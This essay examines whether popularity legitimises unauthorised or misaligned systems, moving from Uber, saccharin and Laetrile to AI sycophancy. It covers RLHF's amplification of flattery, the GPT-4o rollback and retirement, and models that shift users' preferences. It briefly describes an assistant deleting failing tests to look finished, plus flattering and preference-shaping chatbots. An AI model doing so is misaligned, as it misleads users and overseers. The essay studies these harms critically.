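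Scharpf was writing about governments, and Uber can't tax or imprison anybody. But taxi drivers and neighbours also have to live with an unauthorized service, so we can ask why they should accept it. The company usually cites its results, then offers its popularity in place of the public decision it skipped.

Both moves are harder to make under Scharpf's account than they look. He thinks a majority's wishes can bind a minority only if the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare, which rules out the ruthless pursuit of self-interest as well as open hostility. A rider who pushes a button to keep her fares low may not have thought about anyone else. Scharpf's idea of good results also includes courts, individual rights and other safeguards against the abuse of power, so satisfying customers is not enough. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010)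 adds a third element, "throughput", meaning how accountable, transparent and open the process of governing is. A company that hides its cars from inspectors does badly on throughput, no matter how many people ride in them.

### The argument that popularity is enough

The argument for legitimacy after the fact has four premises:

1. Existing rules may protect established companies more than the public.
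2. People can't judge a service they have never tried.
3. Widespread use shows that people want the service.
4. The law should follow what informed people want.

If all four hold, a company that launches without permission and wins people over has given the public a choice that regulators were withholding, and the law should now let it operate. The American law professor Michael Kang, in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), defends most of these steps but draws a more modest conclusion, that such companies can create a "quasi-referendum" on old rules, which is useful even when the company loses. He doesn't think this excuses everything they do, and he concedes that rich, profit-seeking companies lack the lunch-counter protesters' moral seriousness and their claim to be underdogs.

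Miami is a good example for the premise about incumbents. Miami-Dade County required passengers to book any hire car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead and to pay minimum fares more than three times the hourly taxi rate. These rules had no obvious benefit for passengers. Uber started anyway, with more than 10,000 drivers, and paid the drivers' fines. In January 2016 the chairman of the county commission, a former taxi driver, proposed a bill that Uber said would force it out. Uber emailed its customers, he withdrew the proposal within days, and a bill that Uber supported won a first vote by 10 to 2. The county later scrapped many of its taxi rules as well. Kang is probably right that few voters would otherwise have paid attention to such rules.

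But the same rulebook often contains both rules that protect businesses and rules that protect the public. Taxi regulations limited the number of cabs, which mostly helped cab owners, but they also required insurance and checks on drivers. Omari Simmons, reviewing Barry and Pollman's work for Jotwell in 2018, warns that a slightly inefficient rule may still serve the public, and that a company focused on its own problem may eliminate it. Riders' approval is a poor guide to which rules protect the public. Riders notice a shorter wait at once, but they may not learn that a driver was underinsured until there is a crash, and the person he hits may never have used the app.

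A company's own view of the rules is no better a guide to legitimacy than popularity is. When Uber worked only with licensed limousine drivers, its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every trip with its rival Lyft a "criminal misdemeanor", and Uber lobbied cities to prosecute. After Uber launched the same kind of service as Lyft's in 2012, it argued that the rules had never covered the service.

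### Trying a service before judging it

The policy analyst Adam Thierer made the second premise central to his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. This is advice about which rules to write, so a company that breaks existing rules needs a further argument to justify doing so.

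Kang argues that if Uber had obeyed San Francisco's early order to stop, most people would never have ordered a car by phone and would have had no opinion on whether to allow it. He also shows that experience can turn people against a company. The scooter companies Bird and Lime left scooters on pavements without permission, and within about a year they had reached 125 cities and more than ten million rentals. But pedestrians kept having to step around the scooters. The companies temporarily shut down service in Santa Monica and urged users to write to officials and rally at City Hall, but they couldn't get their way as Uber had in Miami. In New York, Airbnb lost support as residents came to blame it for higher rents and noisy visitors, and the city began to enforce strict limits.

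This is the strongest of the four premises, but it doesn't require an unauthorized launch. A city could allow a few hundred cars for a year, or grant a short licence, as a London magistrate did for Uber in 2018. Kang would answer that regulators close to the incumbents often refuse to allow any trial. The argument then supports launching where officials won't permit a trial, which describes Miami fairly well, but it doesn't support a company that never asked for one.

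A trial also shows benefits sooner than many kinds of harm. A tourist finds out in one night whether she likes a rented flat, but rents in the neighbourhood may take years to rise.

### Use as evidence of what people want

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. If a taxi and an Uber are waiting at the same kerb and most people take the Uber, they presumably prefer it. The inference gets weaker as alternatives disappear. If the bus company has cancelled its evening service because so many passengers switched to Uber, someone who rides home by Uber every night may still wish the bus were running.

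David Hume made a similar point in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract". Some philosophers had argued that people consent to a government by staying in the country. Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language can hardly leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on the ship does not mean the man consents to the captain's authority.

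Under American agency law, if an agent buys a house in your name without authority, you can approve the purchase later, and it then usually counts as if you had authorised it from the start. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* lists exceptions. Your approval doesn't bind you if you didn't know the important facts. It doesn't protect the agent from your claims if he obtained it by misrepresentation or if you gave it only to avoid a loss. It also can't take away rights in the property that other people already had. These rules don't settle anything about Uber, because voters and riders aren't an agent's clients, but they show that courts can take later consent seriously without accepting every instance of it.

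Even someone who can easily leave may have preferences that the system itself produced. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a version of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. People can also talk themselves into liking whatever they have. A company can shape preferences directly, as Uber did by heavily subsidising fares. Riders who grew attached to Uber because of those fares were endorsing a service that nobody could have kept running at that price.

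The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a power doesn't help to justify it if that same power produced the acceptance by coercion. Extending this test to softer kinds of influence is difficult, because all advertising and good teaching shape preferences. A reasonable version would ask whether supporters would still approve if they knew how they had come to approve and had given the critics a proper hearing. Influence also has limits. Uber and Lyft spent heavily on a 2016 ballot measure in Austin and lost.

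### Whose wishes count, and who can change them

Even if users are well informed, free to leave and sincere, the law still has to consider people who aren't users. Scharpf worried about decisions whose effects cross borders, such as a German interest rate that puts French people out of work, though they never voted for the people who set it. Airbnb's guests are like the Germans in this example, since their approval is little evidence of what residents put up with. Kang's quasi-referendum works best when the people who benefit and the people who bear the harms vote in the same place, and when officials listen to both.

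The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit raises a different objection in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The slave still has to hope that the master stays kind, and has reason to keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination. On his view, a benefactor whom nobody can check or remove dominates the people he helps, even if they are grateful.

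If Pettit is right, the premise that law should follow informed preference is incomplete, because people also need to be able to act on a later change of mind. For example, California voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020, but the measure made it very difficult for the legislature to change the law later. Voters can still replace it with another ballot measure, at considerable expense.

Pettit's critics, including the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere has a good deal of freedom, even though slavery is wrong for other reasons. Pettit's objection also has little force for a rider who can open another app, but it applies better to a driver who earns most of his income through one company and can lose his account without a hearing.

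### The saccharin protest

Ride-hailing disputes rarely end with evidence that one side was simply wrong, but two American disputes over health products in the 1970s came closer. Popular pressure overcame regulators in both, and scientists later learned much more about whether the regulators had been right.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, was legal, so it was not an unauthorized system. Most diet foods and drinks relied on it after the United States banned its main rival, cyclamates, in 1969. Then a Canadian study found bladder cancers in rats that had eaten large amounts of it. A 1958 law called the Delaney clause prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a ban in March 1977. The agency estimated that saccharin could cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year (Park, 1977, *Sack Saccharin*).

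Consumers and the food industry protested, and more than 100 members of Congress soon supported bills to reverse the decision. In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as a powder or tablet but not in prepared foods, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. Congress wasn't satisfied, and in the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) it stopped the FDA from banning saccharin for 18 months, ordered studies of the risks and benefits, and required a label warning that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals. The act blocked only bans based on studies the government already had, so the FDA could still act if worse evidence appeared. Congress later extended the delay.

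As far as anyone can tell, the protesters were right about the ban. According to California's environmental health agency, OEHHA, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a process that doesn't apply to people, because rat urine is different. The United States government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens the next year. Some experts disagreed. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* notes that a panel of scientific advisers had voted 4 to 3 in 1997 to keep it on the list.

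The protesters in 1977 didn't know about the findings on rat urine, so they were partly lucky to be right about the science. Kenneth Olden, whose institute removed saccharin from the list of carcinogens, still thought that listing it had been a "prudent, protective step", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*. The protesters had better grounds for doubting that the risk justified a ban. By 1984 four independent tests had found cancer in rats, but at doses equivalent to a person drinking about 1,000 cans of diet soda every day, according to Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984). Resources for the Future's *Slim Prospects for Saccharin*, written while the ban was on hold, describes a crude calculation in which the health benefits of avoiding excess weight could roughly cancel out the cancer risk, though it notes that both figures were very uncertain.

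### The campaign for Laetrile

Laetrile was a supposed cancer treatment that its promoters made from apricot kernels and called vitamin B-17. The FDA had never approved it. In *Politics and Science in the Laetrile Controversy*, Petersen and Markle (1979) describe how its supporters failed to persuade scientists and then took the dispute to courts and state legislatures under the slogan "freedom of choice". In a 1977 Harris poll, two-thirds of Americans favoured legalising it in their states. By January 1982, 27 states had done so, according to NZPA's *Laetrile ‘not effective’ as cancer cure*.

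The supporters had some reason to distrust the experts. In the early 1970s Kanematsu Sugiura, a respected researcher at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, found that Laetrile seemed to slow the spread of tumours in mice, and he got the same result when he repeated the experiment twice. The centre didn't publish his findings, and a senior official there later said that doing so would have caused "all kinds of havoc". Someone leaked the data in 1975. Larger tests at the centre found no benefit, including one in which Sugiura and others examined the mice without knowing which had received the drug. By then, however, many people suspected a cover-up.

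In 1982 researchers published a trial of Laetrile in 178 cancer patients. The drug cured nobody, and the researchers saw no substantive improvement in symptoms or length of life. Several patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning or had dangerous amounts of cyanide in their blood, because the body can break Laetrile down into cyanide.

### What could have told them apart at the time

Saccharin and Laetrile were both popular and both opposed by the FDA, so the most useful way to tell them apart was by what users could find out for themselves. Anyone could tell that saccharin made coffee sweet without sugar, so its popularity was good evidence that people valued it, though not that it was safe. A cancer patient who felt better on Laetrile couldn't know how she would have felt without it. Patients who died couldn't testify at the hearings, and some who recovered had also had ordinary treatment.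 According to the FDA, a leading Laetrile doctor in Mexico had treated thousands of Americans but supplied only 12 case histories when the agency asked for proof. Five were incomplete, and the patients in the other seven had all had surgery, chemotherapy or radiation.

In 1978 the National Cancer Institute asked 385,000 doctors, 70,000 other health workers and pro-Laetrile groups for cases of patients who seemed to have benefited from Laetrile. At least 70,000 Americans had used the drug, but the institute received only 93 cases, according to the *Special report on Laetrile* (1978). Twelve cancer specialists then judged the records without knowing who had received which treatment, and found that tumours had responded in six courses of Laetrile. Some doctors may have kept quiet about using an unapproved drug, so these figures can't be used to calculate a success rate. Still, six responses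 was a very poor result from a search designed to find successes, and it was available more than three years before the results of the trial.

Being wrong about Laetrile could also do more harm than being wrong about saccharin. People who gave up saccharin could switch to sugar or go without, and those who kept using it took a small risk with their health. A cancer patient who chose Laetrile might refuse a treatment that worked. Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States v. Rutherford*, Marshall (1979) pointed out that even a harmless drug is dangerous if patients take it in place of an effective one. The Court refused to exempt terminally ill patients from the federal drug law. Marshall added that doctors often can't tell which patients are terminal until afterward, so an exemption for the dying would also reach people whom treatment could have saved.

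Laetrile's supporters could answer that a dying adult has the right to choose a useless drug. That may be true, but the right would be just as strong if only one patient in the country wanted the drug, so the Harris poll does not strengthen it.

An official in 1978 could therefore have treated saccharin and Laetrile differently without knowing how the science would turn out. She could have let people keep using saccharin, with a warning and more research, because they could judge the benefit and mostly bore the risk themselves. She could have allowed Laetrile in a properly run trial and refused to let anyone sell it as a cure.

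### A benefactor who took power without permission

Saccharin and Laetrile mostly affected the people who chose to take them. A hypothetical benefactor whose decisions affect everyone shows what else legitimacy requires. On an island of 10,000 people, the elected council has failed for years to fix the water supply. An engineer takes over the government with the help of the police. Five years later the water is clean, incomes have risen, and 80 percent of the islanders say they want her to stay. But she built her desalination plant in the old harbour, and 300 fishing families lost their living without a hearing. She also runs the only radio station, and nobody can dismiss her.

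In another version of the case, the islanders hold a secret ballot every year on whether to keep her, an independent judge counts it, and the police will obey the result. Her policies and support are the same. On Pettit's view this is a large improvement even if she wins every time, because the islanders no longer depend on her goodwill. The fishing families gain much less, since the other islanders can outvote them every year. The result also depends partly on how good her broadcasts are.

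If the islanders lose the vote again but the families get a hearing, the ruler has to explain her decisions to them, and a panel decides their compensation. Their lives improve, and her government does better by Scharpf's standard of results, which includes protecting minorities. How much her right to rule improves depends on whether she can abolish the panel when she dislikes its decisions. If she can't, the islanders have gained some control over her even without a vote.

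In the last version she can't be removed and the families have no hearing, but the radio station is independent and her critics speak on it every day. If her support falls to 65 percent, that figure is better evidence that she governs well than the 80 percent was, because she had less influence over it. But it still doesn't give anyone the power to act if she starts governing badly.

If the islanders could have only one of these changes, most should probably choose the ballot, because it lets them correct mistakes nobody has thought of yet. The fishing families would have good reason to choose the panel instead. Even with all three changes, the islanders could approve only of her staying in office, and they couldn't change the fact that she took over without asking them. They could keep her in office and still prosecute her for the takeover.

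## What it means for an AI system to be beneficial but misaligned

The phone-bill assistant that started bargaining for its customers was both beneficial and misaligned, because it saved them money in a way its developer had not intended. Here, a system is "beneficial" if people get something of real value from it, whether or not the benefits outweigh the harm, which is often what people are arguing about.

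Misalignment differs from both unreliability and misuse. A translation program that gets one sentence in fifty wrong is useful but unreliable, because it does the intended job and sometimes fails. If its mistakes nearly always made the customer's side of a negotiation sound better, we would suspect that something in its training had rewarded this, and it would start to look misaligned. A swindler who uses a perfectly good translation program to write to foreign victims is misusing it, and the obvious remedy is to stop the swindler. But a program that helps swindlers too readily may also need correcting.

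### Separable, identical and hidden flaws

How much users lose from a correction depends on how the flaw is related to the benefit. Suppose a coding assistant writes good programs but also deletes any test they fail, so that the work looks finished. This flaw is separable from the benefit, because the developer can train the assistant to leave the tests alone and programmers still get good code. Most users would welcome the repair, so the benefit should hardly weaken the will to correct the flaw, although the repair may cost money or make the assistant slower.

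If users value an AI system's flaw, the flaw is itself the benefit. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Someone who likes a chatbot because it always takes her side will notice even a mild correction to this behavior, and may feel that the developer has taken the product away.

While an AI system's flaw stays hidden, users enjoy its benefits and have no complaints, so anyone who proposes a correction is asking them to give up those benefits for protection against a problem they can't see.

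The same flaw can be a benefit to some users and a defect to others. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines users' discussions of ChatGPT, describes people who valued its constant agreement as emotional support in difficult times. Another user complained, "I can't trust its evaluation." That user would be happy to have the flattery removed.

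### How training on approval rewards flattery

Developers commonly train chatbots on human feedback. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how this process can turn a slight bias among the raters into a strong one in the chatbot.

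Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot agrees half the time before this training. When raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects the user, 60 percent prefer the one that agrees. The standard statistical model of such choices turns these odds of 1.5 to 1 into a difference in reward of about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. In the idealised version of the training, each answer's new probability is proportional to

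old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward, as opposed to keeping the chatbot close to what it was. If β is 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, so the chatbot agrees with the false belief 60 percent of the time. If β is 5, the odds are 1.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 7.6 to 1, and it agrees 88 percent of the time.

This example gives every agreeing answer the same score. In practice scores vary, and Shapira and colleagues show that under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. But if a chatbot almost never agreed with the false belief before training, there is little sycophancy for training to amplify.

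Shapira and colleagues also propose that developers subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the chatbot more sycophantic than it was before. Mathematically, this is the smallest change to the trained chatbot that prevents the increase. An engineer could therefore say that the flaw can be separated from the benefit. But users who enjoyed the agreement would still lose it, so the flaw and the benefit remain the same thing as far as the will to correct is concerned.

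### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

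Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific launch test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and chose to launch.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT‑4o's sycophancy was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

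User approval probably helped cause this flaw and certainly helped the model pass review, but it didn't prevent the correction. One likely reason is that people had used the update for only a few days, so few had come to depend on it. OpenAI also had an older version ready that did nearly everything the new one did, and could restore it without anyone's permission. The company later found it much harder to withdraw GPT-4o itself, which people had used for far longer.

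All this is OpenAI's own account, and the company had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake that it fixed quickly. It promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even if user tests looked good, which addresses the decision it got wrong. But it also promised users a choice of several default personalities, which would let people who like flattery choose more of it.

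### What flattery does to people who like it

Restoring an older version didn't remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the bad update, and found that it already sided with users too often. The published paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), covers 11 leading models, which on average affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, although the forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong.

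Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on Reddit and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other version to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

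After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25 percent. They were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants in those also wrote a message to the other person, and 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

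Participants still rated the flattering answers about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". Some of the harm also falls on people whose opinions no developer collects, such as the friend who never gets an apology.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so some of the difference may come from the effect of criticism rather than flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and say that people often took neutral answers for approval. In a later reply to a letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they accept that no single group of people is a perfect standard for how often a chatbot should agree, because users treat it as an adviser, an editor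 and an assistant.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one and found smaller harms. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that the critical chatbot explains part of Cheng and colleagues' result, although it isn't a direct replication because the two studies measured different things.

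In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those assigned a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. Another 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Removing the flattery would disappoint a majority of these people, but a large minority preferred one of the other two chatbots.

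Two other experiments suggest that ordinary chatbots are already highly flattering. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a supportive, a challenging or an unmodified chatbot. People enjoyed the supportive one more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. The unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the supportive one.

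Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an unmodified model with versions told to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 82 percent of the time, the unmodified one 60 percent and the very flattering one 9 percent. Participants in their two studies, who discussed policy or got feedback on emails, found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate either flattering version above the unmodified one. Users may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra praise, in which case a developer would gain little approval by adding flattery but lose some by removing it. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. The choice of version also made no detectable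 difference to the quality of the finished emails, so the objective version showed no benefit on that task to offset its lower ratings.

### When a system can change what people want

If a chatbot can change how people judge their own conduct, it may also change how they judge the chatbot. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. The usual model of an AI system has one fixed reward function, which scores each action by how well it suits the person. The paper lets the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action may then score well for a person today and badly next year, so someone has to decide which scores count.

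The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. The total is zero after two showings and positive from the third. A system that adds up Bob's scores as they come in, and plans at least three steps ahead, therefore does best by converting him, and Bob will then approve of what it did.

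Scoring everything by Bob's final opinion makes the problem worse, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on human feedback resembles this, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Scoring by his first opinion protects Bob, but if someone started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep drawing him back to conspiracy theories even if he later changed his mind.

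Making the system plan only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either, because some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline, for example, is rewarded as soon as someone clicks on it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. One of the cautious rules allows a plan only if the person would prefer it to no action in every state of mind they could end up in, which in Bob's case leaves doing nothing as the only option.

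Suppose 90 percent of a system's users approve of it after a year. Their approval would be good evidence that it had served them well if the system couldn't affect the standards they judge it by. But if it could, we would expect high approval whether it had served them well or had led them to want what it provides, so the approval rate can't distinguish the two cases. This problem is more basic than the usual problems with consent after the fact, because it can arise even when users are well informed, sincere and free to leave.

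High approval doesn't show that the influence was bad, though. A good mathematics teacher also changes what her pupils want, and they thank her for it later. Carroll and colleagues note that the equations in Bob's example could equally describe influence that most people would welcome. To tell good influence from bad, we need evidence from outside the system's influence, such as whether the pupils can solve new problems, or whether the chatbot user's friends think he has become easier to get on with.

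The theory shows what a system gains by changing people, but it doesn't establish how often real systems do so. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some evidence that it happens. Participants usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was about 0.4 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. The difference is small, but people who come to rely on a chatbot for help with personal problems have more to lose if someone corrects it.

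Telling users about the influence may not undo it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot a little less and were less inclined to use it again, but the warning had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

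### A hidden risk that pays off for years

Users' approval is even less informative about a harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose a system gives each user a benefit worth 100 a year but carries a 1 percent chance each year of a loss worth 20,000. The expected loss is 200 a year, so the system leaves each user 100 a year worse off on average. But there is about a 95 percent chance (0.99⁵) that five years pass without the loss. Each user is then 500 ahead and has never seen anything go wrong.

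Five good years also reveal very little about how large the risk is:

| Yearly chance of the loss | Expected result per year | Chance of five years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +80 | 99.5% |
| 0.4% | +20 | 98% |
| 1% | −100 | 95% |
| 2% | −300 | 90% |

The system is worth having only as long as the yearly risk is below 0.5 percent. But a clean record is almost as likely at 1 percent as at 0.4 percent. An inspector who at first considered a 1 percent risk and no risk equally likely should still put the chance of the 1 percent risk at about 49 percent after five clean years.

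A risk is easier to notice if the loss would strike users separately rather than all at once. If a million users each face a separate 1 percent risk per year, about 10,000 of them will suffer the loss in the first year, and somebody will notice. If a single failure with the same annual risk would hit everyone together, having a million users gives no more warning than having one. There is a 95 percent chance that after five years the system will have a million satisfied users and no victims.

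A shared risk of this kind especially weakens the will to correct the system. An official who serves a four-year term has a 96 percent chance of leaving office before the failure happens. If she withdraws the system, every user immediately starts losing 100 a year and can blame her, and she can never point to the disaster she prevented. So she may do nothing even if she cares about the public and believes the 1 percent estimate.

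Harms that affect people one at a time can also stay hidden if the victims don't recognise them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A single user would be unlikely to spot such a pattern, and ratings wouldn't reveal it, because in a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and one said, "it wasn't me".

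Opponents of a system can allege a hidden risk whether or not one exists, and the system's clean record won't disprove it. If the true risk is 0.4 percent, withdrawing the system leaves each user 20 a year worse off on average. Estimates of the risk therefore have to come from other evidence, such as near misses or tests that try to trigger the failure.

The correction might not be popular even with a good estimate of the risk and a cheap repair. Suppose the developer could remove the 1 percent risk by restricting the system, and the restricted version gave each user 60 a year. Users would be 160 a year better off on average, because their expected result would rise from −100 to +60. But in most years they would notice only that their benefit had fallen from 100 to 60.

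## What happened when AI systems that people liked were withdrawn

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI restored the older version in about a day. Removing GPT-4o altogether took two attempts and more than six months. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), people had used it in ChatGPT for 641 days by then, and it was the default model for 451 of them.

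### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. As part of the launch, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. ChatGPT then had about 700 million weekly users. Some users complained that the change had ruined the way they worked, while others described a personal loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

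OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave way almost at once. Platformer reports that he announced GPT-4o's return that Sunday, while GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026) says that the model was back in less than 24 hours. Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work "was a mistake". But according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers and said that OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. For people on the free plan, who were most of ChatGPT's users and had no subscription to cancel, the first withdrawal was permanent.

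OpenAI then tried a milder correction. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. Someone who paid to keep GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore be switched to another model just when she was upset.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the deadline, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. A petition to keep the model had 21,900 signatures by mid-February, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

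OpenAI (2026) justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, while outlets that used ChatGPT's weekly audience estimated about 800,000. OpenAI had helped to make the percentage small, because free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August and subscribers had to pick it over a newer default. The share of subscribers who still used it would have been a better measure of how many people stood to lose something, but OpenAI's announcement didn't include that figure.

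The retirement was also incomplete, because GPT-4o stayed in OpenAI's API, the service that lets programmers build on its models, where some users had already begun to recreate their companions. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, but it kept older ones. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign was still going eight months after the retirement, when OpenAI was about to end the earliest API version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

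In October 2026 one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run it. He compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. Publishing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running an old model, but it would also make the model impossible to correct, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

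GPT-4o's fans were unusually persistent, but other models had devoted fans too. A few days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3, a retired family of Anthropic's models. OpenAI took users' fondness for GPT-4o into account when it developed GPT-5.1, then retired that model from ChatGPT too, on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In November, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans of GPT-5.6 were calling its replacement inferior. Some of the anger over GPT-4o was therefore probably ordinary annoyance at losing a familiar product.

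### OpenAI's reasons

GPT-4o is weak evidence about unauthorized systems because OpenAI built, approved and sold it, but it is better evidence about misaligned ones. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon wrote that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". He was speaking for himself and later deleted the post.

OpenAI said publicly that it was retiring GPT-4o because most people had moved to GPT-5.2, the newer models now offered adjustable warmth, and retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. In internal meetings, officials said the company found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal article that appears in To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, summarising the same article, adds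 that they wanted to move users to safer models. The Journal's reporters thought that people loved the model and were harmed by it for the same reason, its habit of mirroring and encouraging them. If so, OpenAI could not have fixed the flaw without removing what fans wanted to keep.

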